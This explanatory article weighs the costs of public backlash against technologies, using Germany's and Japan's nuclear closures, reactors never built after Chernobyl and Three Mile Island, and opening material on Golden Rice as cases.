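# When public backlash against a technology costs more than it protects

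## What it means for a backlash to cost more than it protects

Public opposition can slow a technology, confine it to a few countries or end its use. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and some vaccines have all met such opposition, and campaigners now press for restraint on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents usually act to prevent harm, and sometimes they succeed. But people who go without a technology also lose its benefits, such as cleaner electricity or protection from a disease. Economists, epidemiologists and historians have tried to work out when that loss was larger than the harm prevented.

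It is hard to weigh the harm a backlash causes against the harm it prevents, because the victims of a technology are usually much easier to identify than the victims of a backlash. When a reactor melts down or a vaccine injures a child, there is a place, a date and often a name. When a country closes reactors and burns more coal, the extra deaths appear as a slightly higher rate of heart and lung disease, and no doctor can say which patients would have lived. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with a 1968 passage in which the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that a six-year-old girl who needs an operation will draw a flood of small donations, while few people will react to news that underfunded hospitals are letting a few more patients die. The paper also cites Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987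 and whose family received over $700,000 from strangers.

In two studies they asked people to rate how important it was to save the victims in short accident scenarios. The largest influence was the share of those at risk whom a rescue could save, which for one child in a well is everybody. Later experiments on charitable giving have often found little or no extra generosity toward identified victims, so the psychological effect may be weak. The problem of knowledge remains even if it is. Nobody can interview the person who died because a power station was never built. (Some victims of a technology are just as hard to find: a cancer from low-dose radiation looks like any other cancer.)

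### The terms

A *backlash* is public opposition strong enough to change what governments, firms or buyers do with a technology. A *foregone benefit* is a good that people would have had if nobody had slowed the technology. *Harm avoided* is the damage the technology would have done in the period when opposition slowed or stopped it. Because neither the benefit nor the harm happened, estimating them requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the backlash.

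*Attribution* is the share of a delay caused by public concern rather than by cost, technical failure or rival industries. *Substitute risk* is the harm done by whatever people use instead of the technology, such as coal instead of nuclear power. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects American cases in which efforts to reduce one risk created another.

Warnings can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* (a false positive in statistics) is a warning that led to restrictions although the feared harm was absent or small. A *missed warning* (a false negative) is a sound warning that people ignored or acted on late.

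The number of false alarms depends on how one defines them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, requires that a regulator acted on the suspected risk and that later evidence gives at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. By that test, the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism was not a false alarm, because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although parents who refused it were part of a backlash. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the test, in an earlier paper by Hansen and colleagues, labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

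A backlash can do net harm even when the warning behind it is sound, if people switch to something worse. A false alarm may do little harm if a good replacement is available.

### Four links

Someone who claims that a backlash did more harm than good has to establish all of the following:

1. Public concern changed a decision by a government, a firm or buyers.
2. That decision slowed the technology.
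3. Something else took the technology's place.
4. The result was worse than the harm avoided.

Concern is easy to document, and writers often record only that. But loud concern may change nothing. Hansen and Tickner, for example, set aside a group of supposed false alarms because no authority had ever acted on them. When a decision does follow, it may have several causes. A utility that closes an old reactor may be responding to protesters, cheap gas, a repair bill or all three.

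Banning a technology does not necessarily delay it. If a government bans a product that is not ready for sale, the ban does no harm until the product would have worked. Much of the argument over Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply vitamin A, is about how much breeding problems would have delayed it anyway.

Judging a backlash also requires evidence about what replaced the technology. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) describes how Japan burned more imported fossil fuel after the 2011 Fukushima accident, while higher electricity prices led households to use less power. Using less power carries risks too, so it should be counted as part of the replacement.

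The harm a backlash causes and the harm it prevents have to be compared for the same people over the same years. The comparison must also count any good done by whatever replaced the technology. Hansen and Tickner make this point about false alarms, where the net cost of a mistaken rule includes the costs and benefits of the alternatives people turned to.

The claim is true only if every link holds, so the probabilities multiply. If a reader gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The argument can therefore be plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

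### An invented example

Every figure in this example is made up. A power plant closes. Had it stayed open, accidents would have killed 10 people a year on average. The plant that replaces it kills 100 people a year through air pollution. Public concern explains 40% of the closure, and rising costs explain the rest. The loss due to the backlash is

attribution × (substitute deaths − harm avoided) = 0.4 × (100 − 10) = 36 deaths a year.

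The 40% applies to both numbers in the bracket, so public concern accounts for 40 of the 100 pollution deaths and 4 of the 10 accident deaths avoided.

The answer depends a good deal on the inputs. In the table below, the substitute always kills 100 people a year, and a negative number means the backlash saved lives on balance.

| Expected accident deaths a year if the plant runs | Concern explains 10% | Concern explains 40% | Concern explains 80% |
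|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 36 | 72 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −10 | −40 | −80 |

The share of the closure that concern explains affects how much harm the backlash did, but not whether it did harm. Even if that share is only a tenth, there is still a loss. The accident risk can turn the loss into a gain, and it is usually the number that people know least about. Ten expected deaths a year could mean a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the expected toll is 100 a year and the backlash did no net harm. At one in fifty, it saved 40 lives a year. The record of such rare accidents is too short to tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred with much confidence, so a critic and a defender of the backlash can both start from the same record.

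The 40% is ambiguous. It might mean that the plant closed ten years early and protest accounts for four of those years, or that the plant would have had a 40% chance of staying open if nobody had protested. Both readings give 36. But suppose the owner could have coped with either the protests or the repair bills, and closed the plant only because both came at once. Then removing either one would have kept the plant open, so one historian could fairly attribute the whole closure to public concern and another could attribute all of it to repair costs.

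### Units for adding up harm

Counting deaths is crude because it ignores how much longer each person would have lived. A *life year* is one year of life for one person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that air pollution mostly kills frail people who would have lived another 10 years, while an accident kills people of all ages who would have lived another 40 on average. The substitute then takes 1,000 life years a year, and the accidents would have taken 400. The backlash therefore causes a net loss of 0.4 × 600 = 240 life years a year. The substitute causes ten times as many deaths as the accidents would have, but only two and a half times the loss of life years. The break-even accident risk falls from 100 deaths a year to 25.

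Government officials still disagree about whether a young life should count for more. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but it withdrew the guidance in a February 2026 Federal Register notice.

To compare deaths with money, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, the amount used in policy to value small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one death prevented. In EPA (2022), science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency explained that a one-in-a-million cut in yearly risk for each of 310 million people adds up to 310 statistical lives. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It corresponds to a million people who would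 each pay $14.20 to lower their own risk of death by one in a million. At that value, the 36 deaths in the example come to about $511 million a year.

The method also has critics inside government. ABC News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone because it judged the estimates too uncertain. Fine particles cause much of the harm from burning coal, so the same uncertainty affects many estimates of substitute risk.

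### Precaution and the value of waiting

The *precautionary principle* is the rule that authorities may take protective measures before a risk is fully proven. It has no agreed wording, and the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* mentions at least 19 definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, sorts them by strength. The weak form comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. It says that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The strong form, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, drops the mention of cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

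Neidell and colleagues object that the precautionary principle draws attention to the risk of acting and away from the risk of the alternative. This objection is fair against the strong form of the principle, but weaker against the Rio wording. It is weaker still against the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which requires officials to examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction and to review their measures as evidence comes in. Kaivanto argues that the weak form, properly read, requires a regulator to consider the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the technology if wrongly blocking it would do little harm by comparison, and allow it if wrongly blocking it would do far more. In between, it should wait and monitor.

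Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, argue against weighing harms and benefits when an action could cause ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. They reserve the precautionary principle for these cases and hold that the only sound policy is to rule the action out. Much depends on whether advanced AI could cause ruin, and economists who calculate how much risk would justify delaying it treat that question in very different ways.

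*Option value* is the gain from waiting to learn more before taking a step that cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea to environmental economics. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates it with a forest that its owner can keep or turn into farmland. Clearing the forest is worth 140. Keeping it is worth 320 if it later proves to hold valuable genetic material and 60 if it does not. Clearing it today rules out keeping it later, so the owner gains by waiting if they can find out which case is true before they choose.

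The harm from delay can be irreversible too. The OECD's economists note that warming builds up while a government waits for better climate science. Likewise, approving a technology later doesn't bring back the people who died without it during a pause. Some knowledge also comes only with use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as a technology spreads. Opponents who stop a technology completely keep the option of never adopting it, but they give up the knowledge that comes from using it.

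A ban can also stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. Critics of the Commission's guidance say it wrongly assumes that officials can easily reverse a precautionary decision once the science changes. In practice, a ban itself persuades people that the banned thing is dangerous, and the OECD gives genetically modified organisms as an example.

### Consent, fairness and earned distrust

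In a total of 36 deaths a year, every death counts equally, whoever dies and whether or not they agreed to the risk. Most people judge risk differently, and accept dangers on a ski slope that they would never accept from a factory. The EPA (2021) acknowledges in its guidelines that a value of a statistical life should ideally reflect whether people chose a risk and could control it. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette goes further and argues that the public is the proper judge of hazards that society imposes on it, and that the public generally prefers to keep out an unsafe technology even if that means losing some safe ones.

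Some people hold what Kaivanto calls "protected values", which they will not give up for any amount of benefit. No estimate of deaths will change the mind of someone who holds such a value about, say, altering the genes of food plants. Advocates of a technology can also hold protected values, if they regard any obstacle to innovation as unacceptable.

Fairness concerns who bears the risk and who benefits. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Jenni and Loewenstein cite, holds that society should spread risks of death equally or in proportion to expected benefits. In the invented example, the 10 accident deaths would fall on one town beside the plant, and that town might object even if it accepted the estimates. But the 100 pollution deaths would fall on people downwind of the replacement, who did not consent either and probably never learned there was a choice. Lack of consent and unfairness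 are therefore objections to many closures as well as to many plants.

Of the omitted harms, distrust is the hardest to repair, because people judge a new assurance partly by whether earlier ones held up. The OECD study of precaution lists the drug thalidomide, the pesticide DDT and the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State among the scandals that damaged public faith in official reassurance. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to cast doubt on evidence against their products. In Kaivanto's formal model of regulatory decisions, a public that no longer trusts science learns nothing from scientific findings, so each group falls back on its own view of which mistake would be worse. The groups then polarise even if everyone is being reasonable.

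Suppose the operator of the invented plant had once hidden a leak, and half of the public concern began the day the town found out. The formula would still attribute all 36 deaths to the backlash, even though at least 18 of them trace back to the operator.

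## Before-and-after studies of nuclear plants closed or never built

Several governments closed working reactors, or stopped building new ones, after an accident frightened the public. The closures have known dates, so economists can compare electricity supply, pollution and deaths before and after. But fuel prices, weather and demand also change over those years, so each study must estimate what would have happened without the closure. This is manageable for plants that closed suddenly but much harder for plants that were never built, because researchers have to estimate decades of construction that didn't happen.

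### Germany

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted down. Four days later the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline. By May it had decided to keep them closed and to shut the rest by 2022.

Public concern clearly changed Germany's decision on when to close its nuclear plants. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, report that about 250,000 people protested in the weeks after the Fukushima accident, and argue that nothing about the economics of German reactors had changed. It is less clear what would have happened without the protests. After decades of earlier protest, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already negotiated a phase-out by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later pushed the last closures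 back into the 2030s, then reversed that after Fukushima. So the 2011 protests shortened the life of an industry already due to close by roughly ten years.

Jarvis and his colleagues first compared the twelve months on either side of 15 March 2011 at similar levels of demand. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours in an average hour, and plants burning hard coal, lignite (soft brown coal) and gas replaced most of it. But hourly records for individual plants begin only in 2015, so this comparison could not identify which plants increased their output. This matters because coal plants can differ greatly in how much they pollute and how many people live nearby. Coal also became cheaper between 2011 and 2015 while gas became more expensive, so coal plants would have gained share from gas plants anyway.

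To get around both problems they used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The procedure had four steps:

1. They trained the model on about 4.5 million records from 2015 to 2017 to predict how hard each plant runs in a given hour. The inputs included electricity demand minus wind and solar output, the weather, each plant's running costs and the availability of other plants. The model treated each border crossing where Germany trades electricity as if it were a plant.
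2. They used the model to predict every plant's output for each hour from 2010 to 2017, as things actually were.
3. They supposed that the ten reactors closed by 2017 had kept running at 80% of capacity, subtracted that electricity from demand, and predicted everything again.
4. They took the difference between the two predictions as the effect of the closures.

On data held back from training, the model explained 61% of the hourly variation in plants' operation and 93% of the annual variation. An ordinary linear regression explained 37% and 63%. The annual figure matters more because the final estimates are yearly totals. The training data covered only years after the first closures, and the model does not produce a standard margin of error.

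Nuclear output fell by 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of that, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13%. The researchers combined each plant's extra emissions with existing figures for the health damage from large European coal plants to estimate about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million.

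| Effect of the closures | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of running the power system | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Avoided accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (the items are rounded) | 12.2 |

A defender of the phase-out would dispute the estimate for accident risk and waste, which is among the smallest numbers in the table. Earlier studies put this cost at €1 to €4 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and Jarvis and his colleagues used $3. Multiplying that by ten raises the benefit of closure to only about $2 billion a year.

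They also worked out how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the closures cost about $250 billion. A high estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even if Germany would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in those 21 years. One study they cite estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least that large somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which implies a chance below 1%. Even if the true risk were thirty times higher, the closures would still cost more than the expected accident damage they prevented.

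A worse accident would narrow the gap a little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that spending on remediation and compensation after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was nearly a trillion dollars. At that cost, the break-even chance falls from a third to a quarter. The researchers acknowledge that very cautious voters might still prefer a certain, moderate loss to a small chance of an enormous one, but they think this would take an extreme degree of caution.

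Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published the study under the same title with a lower estimate of €3 to €8 billion a year. Part of the drop comes from the switch from dollars to euros, since $12.2 billion is between €10 and €11 billion. The published abstract doesn't explain the rest, but two choices in the earlier version could account for it. The first is the value assigned to each death. With the OECD's figure for Germany, about $3 million, the total falls to $6.4 billion.

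The second is how to count the deaths. As a check, the researchers had also estimated pollution from air monitors near the plants, counting only people living within 20 kilometres. That method gave about 540 deaths a year, valued at $4.3 billion, and would lower the total to about $7.8 billion. Either change alone puts the total inside the published range, so the revision probably came from this part of the calculation.

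Even at the low end of the published estimates, €3 billion a year, the phase-out is a clear loss. For the phase-out to break even, the chance of an accident would have to be about 10%, at least ten times the chance estimated from past accidents.

The German figures leave out some harm. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, points out that the 1,100 deaths are all in Germany, although smoke crosses borders. But the figures may overstate the harm if the phase-out led Germany to build more wind and solar power. When Jarvis and his colleagues assumed that Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017 without the closures, their estimate of the cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

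Newer estimates are higher, though the highest come from WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power. WePlanet (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out up to March 2026. Its earlier report, *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated 19,200 deaths and 730 million tonnes. The new total averages 1,600 deaths a year. Some of the increase over the 1,100 a year in the Jarvis estimates is expected, because the remaining reactors have closed since 2017. But WePlanet assumes that coal supplied 98% of the replacement electricity until 2023, while in the Jarvis estimates hard coal and lignite together supplied about two-thirds at most. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also use hourly generation data and find that the closures raised avoidable carbon emissions.

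In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Jarvis said that people discussing the phase-out had focused on electricity prices and carbon, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best". In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out.

An older American case had similar results. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, shut two large nuclear plants. Edson Severnini's *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017) found that coal plants made up the lost output, that particle pollution rose around them, and that babies in the most affected counties weighed less at birth. The company closed the plants over safety problems, not protests, so the study is evidence about the risks of replacing nuclear power and tells us little about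 backlash. The lower birth weights do suggest that counting only deaths misses part of the harm.

### Japan

By May 2012 Japan had stopped all its nuclear reactors, which had supplied over 30% of its electricity. Power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% within four years. The closures raised electricity bills, and Neidell and colleagues found that more people died because they heated their homes less.

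Japan had ten electricity regions, each with a single company. To raise household prices, a company needed the economy ministry's permission and had to justify the increase by its costs. Prices therefore rose in sudden steps, at different times in different regions, for reasons that had little to do with household demand. Between January 2011 and December 2014 they rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, 33% in Hokkaido, in the cold north, and 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power.

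The researchers compared 21 large cities month by month from 2007 to 2014, allowing for lasting differences between cities and for changes that affected all of them. Households cut their electricity use one to two months after a price rise, and cut it most in winter, when most Japanese homes heat with electric air conditioners. More people already died in very cold months than in mild ones, and they found that this difference was larger where electricity had become more expensive. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths to the price rises between 2011 and 2014. The 21 cities hold 28% of the population, and scaling the estimate to the whole country gives over 4,500 deaths.

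The design is good because a national trend, such as an ageing population or a campaign to save power after the earthquake, cannot easily explain why deaths in cold months rose most where prices rose most. Scaling the result up to the whole country is less reliable because the 21 cities are all large, and people in small towns may heat their homes differently. The researchers also had no direct records of electricity use and worked it out from household spending surveys. The surveys' city-level figures cover only households of two or more people, which leaves out the many frail old people who live alone.

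Part of the price increase came from world oil prices, which passed $100 a barrel in 2012, rather than from the closures. But the 4,500 deaths include only those from cold homes, not any from the smoke of the restarted fossil-fuel plants. Shikoku had relied on nuclear power about as much as Hokkaido, but its prices rose less because it switched mostly to cheap coal. Its residents presumably paid less for heating but breathed more smoke.

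The researchers compare their figure with a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier draft of the study, concludes that the decision to stop nuclear power contributed to more deaths than the accident. That comparison leaves out deaths from the evacuation, which Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put at an estimated 1,232 in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Adding these brings the accident's toll to about 1,360, which is more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities but well below the national figure.

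People disagree about whether to attribute the evacuation deaths to fear or to the accident. Those who think the authorities evacuated more people than the radiation justified will count many of the deaths as harm done by fear. But anyone deciding whether to run reactors should count them as harm from accidents, because any government is likely to evacuate after a meltdown.

Closing Japan's other reactors could not undo the Fukushima accident, so the benefit to count is the harm avoided from further accidents between 2011 and 2014, not Fukushima's own death toll. Japan had 54 reactors, about an eighth of the world's total, so the accident rate that Jarvis and his colleagues cite implies a 0.2% to 0.6% chance of another accident like Fukushima there over four years. At 1,360 deaths per accident, that is three to eight expected deaths, compared with 4,500 from cold homes.

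Closing Japan's reactors also cost more money than it was likely to save. One estimate puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at up to 80 trillion yen. Multiplied by the chance of a similar accident over the period, that gives an expected saving of under half a trillion. Japan's economy ministry put the cost of replacing nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year, or about 12 trillion over the period. Japanese reactors face more earthquakes than most, but they would have to be more than 25 times as dangerous as the average reactor for the closures to break even.

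It is harder to tell in Japan than in Germany how much of this was due to public concern. Neidell and his colleagues say that the accident revived the anti-nuclear movement, but three reactors had just melted down, and a calm regulator might also have closed similar plants for inspection. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, quote the chairman of Japan's independent investigation, who called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". Fukushima Daiichi had a 5.7-metre sea wall. The Onagawa plant, closer to the epicentre and hit by waves of similar height, stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely. Japanese people therefore had reason to distrust the industry. But an inspection could have identified the plants with low walls within months, whereas the first reactor did not restart until August 2015.

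### The plants that nobody built

The claimed losses are much larger for plants that countries would have built if Chernobyl had not happened. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a draft marked preliminary, estimates that the world lost 318 million life years to air pollution because of the disaster.

The first is the number of missing plants. In the 34 countries that have ever had nuclear power, the researchers compared the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after April 1986. Growth was lower by 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over 38 years that gives

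0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389.

The second number is the life years each plant saves. Using satellite measurements, the researchers found that haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15% after a plant opened. They excluded China from this estimate because the effect there was much larger and China had little nuclear power until recently. They converted haze into fine particles with a NASA method, and particles into life expectancy with an index from the University of Chicago. Combined with local population figures, this gave 816,058 life years per plant. Multiplying by 389 gives the 318 million.

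The researchers write that the figure "should not be interpreted literally", for two reasons. Their pollution data begin in 2001, fifteen years after Chernobyl, and a plant opened in 1990 might have displaced more or less fossil fuel than a recent one. They also could not rigorously quantify the accidents the missing plants might have had, because meltdowns are rare.

The first number is a count of reactors, while the second is for a whole plant, which often has several reactors, so multiplying them probably counts some benefits more than once. The multiplication also gives every missing plant the full 816,058 life years, so one that would have opened in 2023 counts for as much as one that would have opened in 1987.

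The estimate of 389 missing reactors is uncertain. It assumes that growth would have continued at its old pace for 38 years, and it exceeds the number of reactors operating in the world in 1985. But the researchers chose their smallest estimate. When they allowed for national income, the fall in growth was 0.683 reactors a year, which would mean about 880 missing reactors.

The German study allows a rough check of the published figure. It attributes 1,100 deaths a year to the closure of eight to ten reactors, or about 120 deaths per reactor per year. If the 389 missing reactors had opened at a steady rate, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years by 2024. At the German rate, their absence caused nearly 900,000 deaths. If each person who died lost ten years of life, the total loss is about 9 million life years, a thirty-fifth of the published figure.

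Another estimate is closer to 9 million than to 318 million. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the US National Research Council found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year, or at most about a hundred per reactor. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s and are dirtier in poorer countries, so 9 million may well be too low, but 318 million looks far too high.

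Makarin and his colleagues left out accident risk, but it can be bounded. At the same worldwide accident rate as before, 7,400 extra reactor-years would have brought between 0.08 and 0.2 expected accidents of Fukushima's size or larger. Scientific American reports that Chernobyl's radiation will cause tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years. A pessimistic assumption of 50,000 deaths per accident, at 20 life years each, gives a million life years lost per accident and an expected loss of at most 200,000 life years from the extra reactors. Even the low estimate of the life years lost without those reactors is over forty times larger. This count leaves out lost homes and farmland, which for many people are the main objection to nuclear power.

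The backlash may even have made accidents more likely. Makarin and his colleagues found that, after Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to reactors elsewhere. Owners kept old reactors running past their planned retirement to meet demand, and older plants have more accidents. The researchers cite engineering estimates of 1,000 core-damage events per 100 million reactor-years for reactors built in the 1960s and 1970s, compared with 3 to 60 for newer designs.

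### How much of the slowdown was public fear?

According to Scientific American, about 20 new reactors came online each year in the fifteen years before Chernobyl. Five years after the accident, the average was four. The accident does not explain the whole drop, because reactors take years to build, and most of those that failed to open around 1990 would have needed to start construction before April 1986. Some had stalled during construction, and companies had never ordered many of the others.

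The turning point came earlier in the United States. Poberejsky and Gex place it at the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The accident exposed nearby residents to less radiation, on average, than they would normally receive in two days. The researchers compared the United States after 1979 with a stand-in built from countries with similar nuclear programmes. By this comparison, the United States has about 200 fewer reactors than expected.

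They also estimate that nuclear power would have prevented 2.3 million American deaths from air pollution. That estimate assumes a grid with 94% nuclear electricity and reactors about three times as powerful as the real ones, which they infer from the loss of nuclear patents after 1979. Their estimate of the number of missing reactors depends less on such assumptions.

Makarin and his colleagues attribute 173 missing American plants to Chernobyl. These must be largely the same reactors as the 200 that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to Three Mile Island, so adding the two estimates would count most of them twice. The two teams attribute the same gap to different accidents, which suggests that the method can't establish much about causes.

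Forty percent of American reactor cancellations happened before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have met average consumption in 2016. Growth in electricity demand slowed around the time the price stopped falling, and utilities no longer needed many of the reactors they had ordered when they expected fast growth.

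Costs were also out of control early. A public power consortium in Washington State tried to build five plants at three sites with three different reactor designs, and the project ended in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

But the accident at Three Mile Island made the industry's problems much worse. Companies had cancelled only three American reactors during construction before the accident, and cancelled 32 between 1980 and 1984. Some of these companies might have coped with slowing demand or the accident alone, but not both together.

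### Construction costs and changing rules

The role of construction costs is the hardest to settle, because high costs can be a cause of the decline in reactor building or a result of the backlash. A reactor in North America or Europe costs $6 billion to $12 billion, according to Scientific American. Part of this cost comes from stricter safety standards, and part comes from the decline itself, since a country that builds few reactors has few experienced workers, and inexperienced ones make mistakes that cause delays.

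Critics of regulation put more weight on rules that change during construction. According to Makarin and his colleagues, American regulators could impose new requirements on a half-built plant, and citizens could object after the regulator had approved it. Two utilities abandoned a pair of reactors in South Carolina in 2017 after delays and overruns. The estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and the builders continued only because the federal government promised financial support. Since the 1980s, companies worldwide have stopped construction on 90 reactors, 40 of them American.

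In *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the same research, Qian (2023) found that construction delays in democracies drove the worldwide slowdown. This fits the idea that public pressure worked by raising costs. A utility that cancels a reactor for financial reasons may be responding indirectly to protest, and a historian who treats cost and public concern as rival explanations will miss this.

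However, public fear does not explain every expensive rule. Equipment failure and operator error caused the accident at Three Mile Island, and design flaws and negligence caused Chernobyl. Some of the new requirements corrected real faults and made plants safer. No study here separates the cost of those requirements from the cost of rules that achieved nothing.

China is the main evidence that high costs are avoidable. Makarin and his colleagues put recent Chinese reactors at four to six years and about $2 billion each. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, credit the country with reining in the rise in costs that has held back nuclear power elsewhere. They suggest that other countries could learn from it by strengthening both their regulations and their domestic supply chains. If they are right, strict rules are compatible with cheap reactors,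 and the damage in the West came more from rules that kept changing and an industry that kept losing its builders. (Chinese wages are lower too, so Western countries could not expect to match Chinese prices.)

### Fossil-fuel interests

Makarin and his colleagues argue that public fear of nuclear power benefited competing industries. They examined 381 American fossil-fuel companies that made political donations between 1979 and 2014. Compared with other firms, these companies gave about 40% more in the 1986 election cycle, when the Chernobyl accident happened, than in the one before, and about 49% more over the following decade. Their donations jumped again after Fukushima. Members of Congress who received more of this money were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power before Chernobyl, but more likely to do so afterwards, especially when the vote was close.

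The timing suggests that donations bought votes, but companies may instead have given to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. The estimated increase in donations in 1986 also came mostly from more companies giving, and it is only weakly distinguishable statistically from no change.

The newspaper evidence has less of this problem because it uses each newspaper's reliance on fossil-fuel advertising in the six months before Chernobyl. After the accident, newspapers with twice the reliance increased their anti-nuclear articles by over 20% more. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy significantly more advertising, so any influence they had came through editors' awareness of where their revenue came from.

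In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament, and Margaret Thatcher's government wanted nuclear power partly to depend less on the miners. After Chernobyl, the sponsored members gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than their colleagues, when the average member gave 0.02. They did not talk more about hospitals or health in general, and members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, so concern for public safety alone probably doesn't explain the speeches. It is hard to know what the speeches achieved, because parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters and a central board made most of the decisions.

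The German companies that lost reactors recovered some of their losses for a similar reason. All four also owned fossil-fuel plants, which earned more when electricity became scarcer. Jarvis and his colleagues estimate that operating profits at German hard-coal plants rose by 64%.

Lobbyists depended on public fear, so public concern was still a cause, but their influence means that a protester in 1986 bears less of the responsibility than the totals suggest. If public concern explains only a tenth of the missing reactors, the loss is between about 1 million life years, using the German death rate, and 32 million, using the estimate by Makarin and his colleagues. If it explains four-fifths, the range is 7 million to 254 million. Uncertainty about deaths per reactor changes the result by a factor of about 35, and uncertainty about the share due to public concern changes it by a factor of eight.

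Some of the loss may still be reversible. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reports renewed interest in nuclear power as governments worry about their energy supplies. Countries that kept building can expand now, but those that stopped have to train builders again first, and their coal and gas plants will keep running in the meantime.

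## Simulations of genetically modified crops never planted

Germany's reactors ran for decades before the government closed them, so economists could compare the years before and after. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, has almost no such history. Filipino farmers grew small amounts of it for about two years, and no country grows it commercially today. To estimate the harm done by the opposition, researchers therefore have to simulate a world in which millions of farmers planted it, and the result depends mostly on when the rice would have been ready.

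### What Golden Rice is for

The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, the pigment that makes carrots orange. Rice plants produce beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. In Golden Rice, two added genes restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five lack enough vitamin A. Every year 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind as a result, and more than half of those die within a year. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, so children die of common infections that they would otherwise survive.

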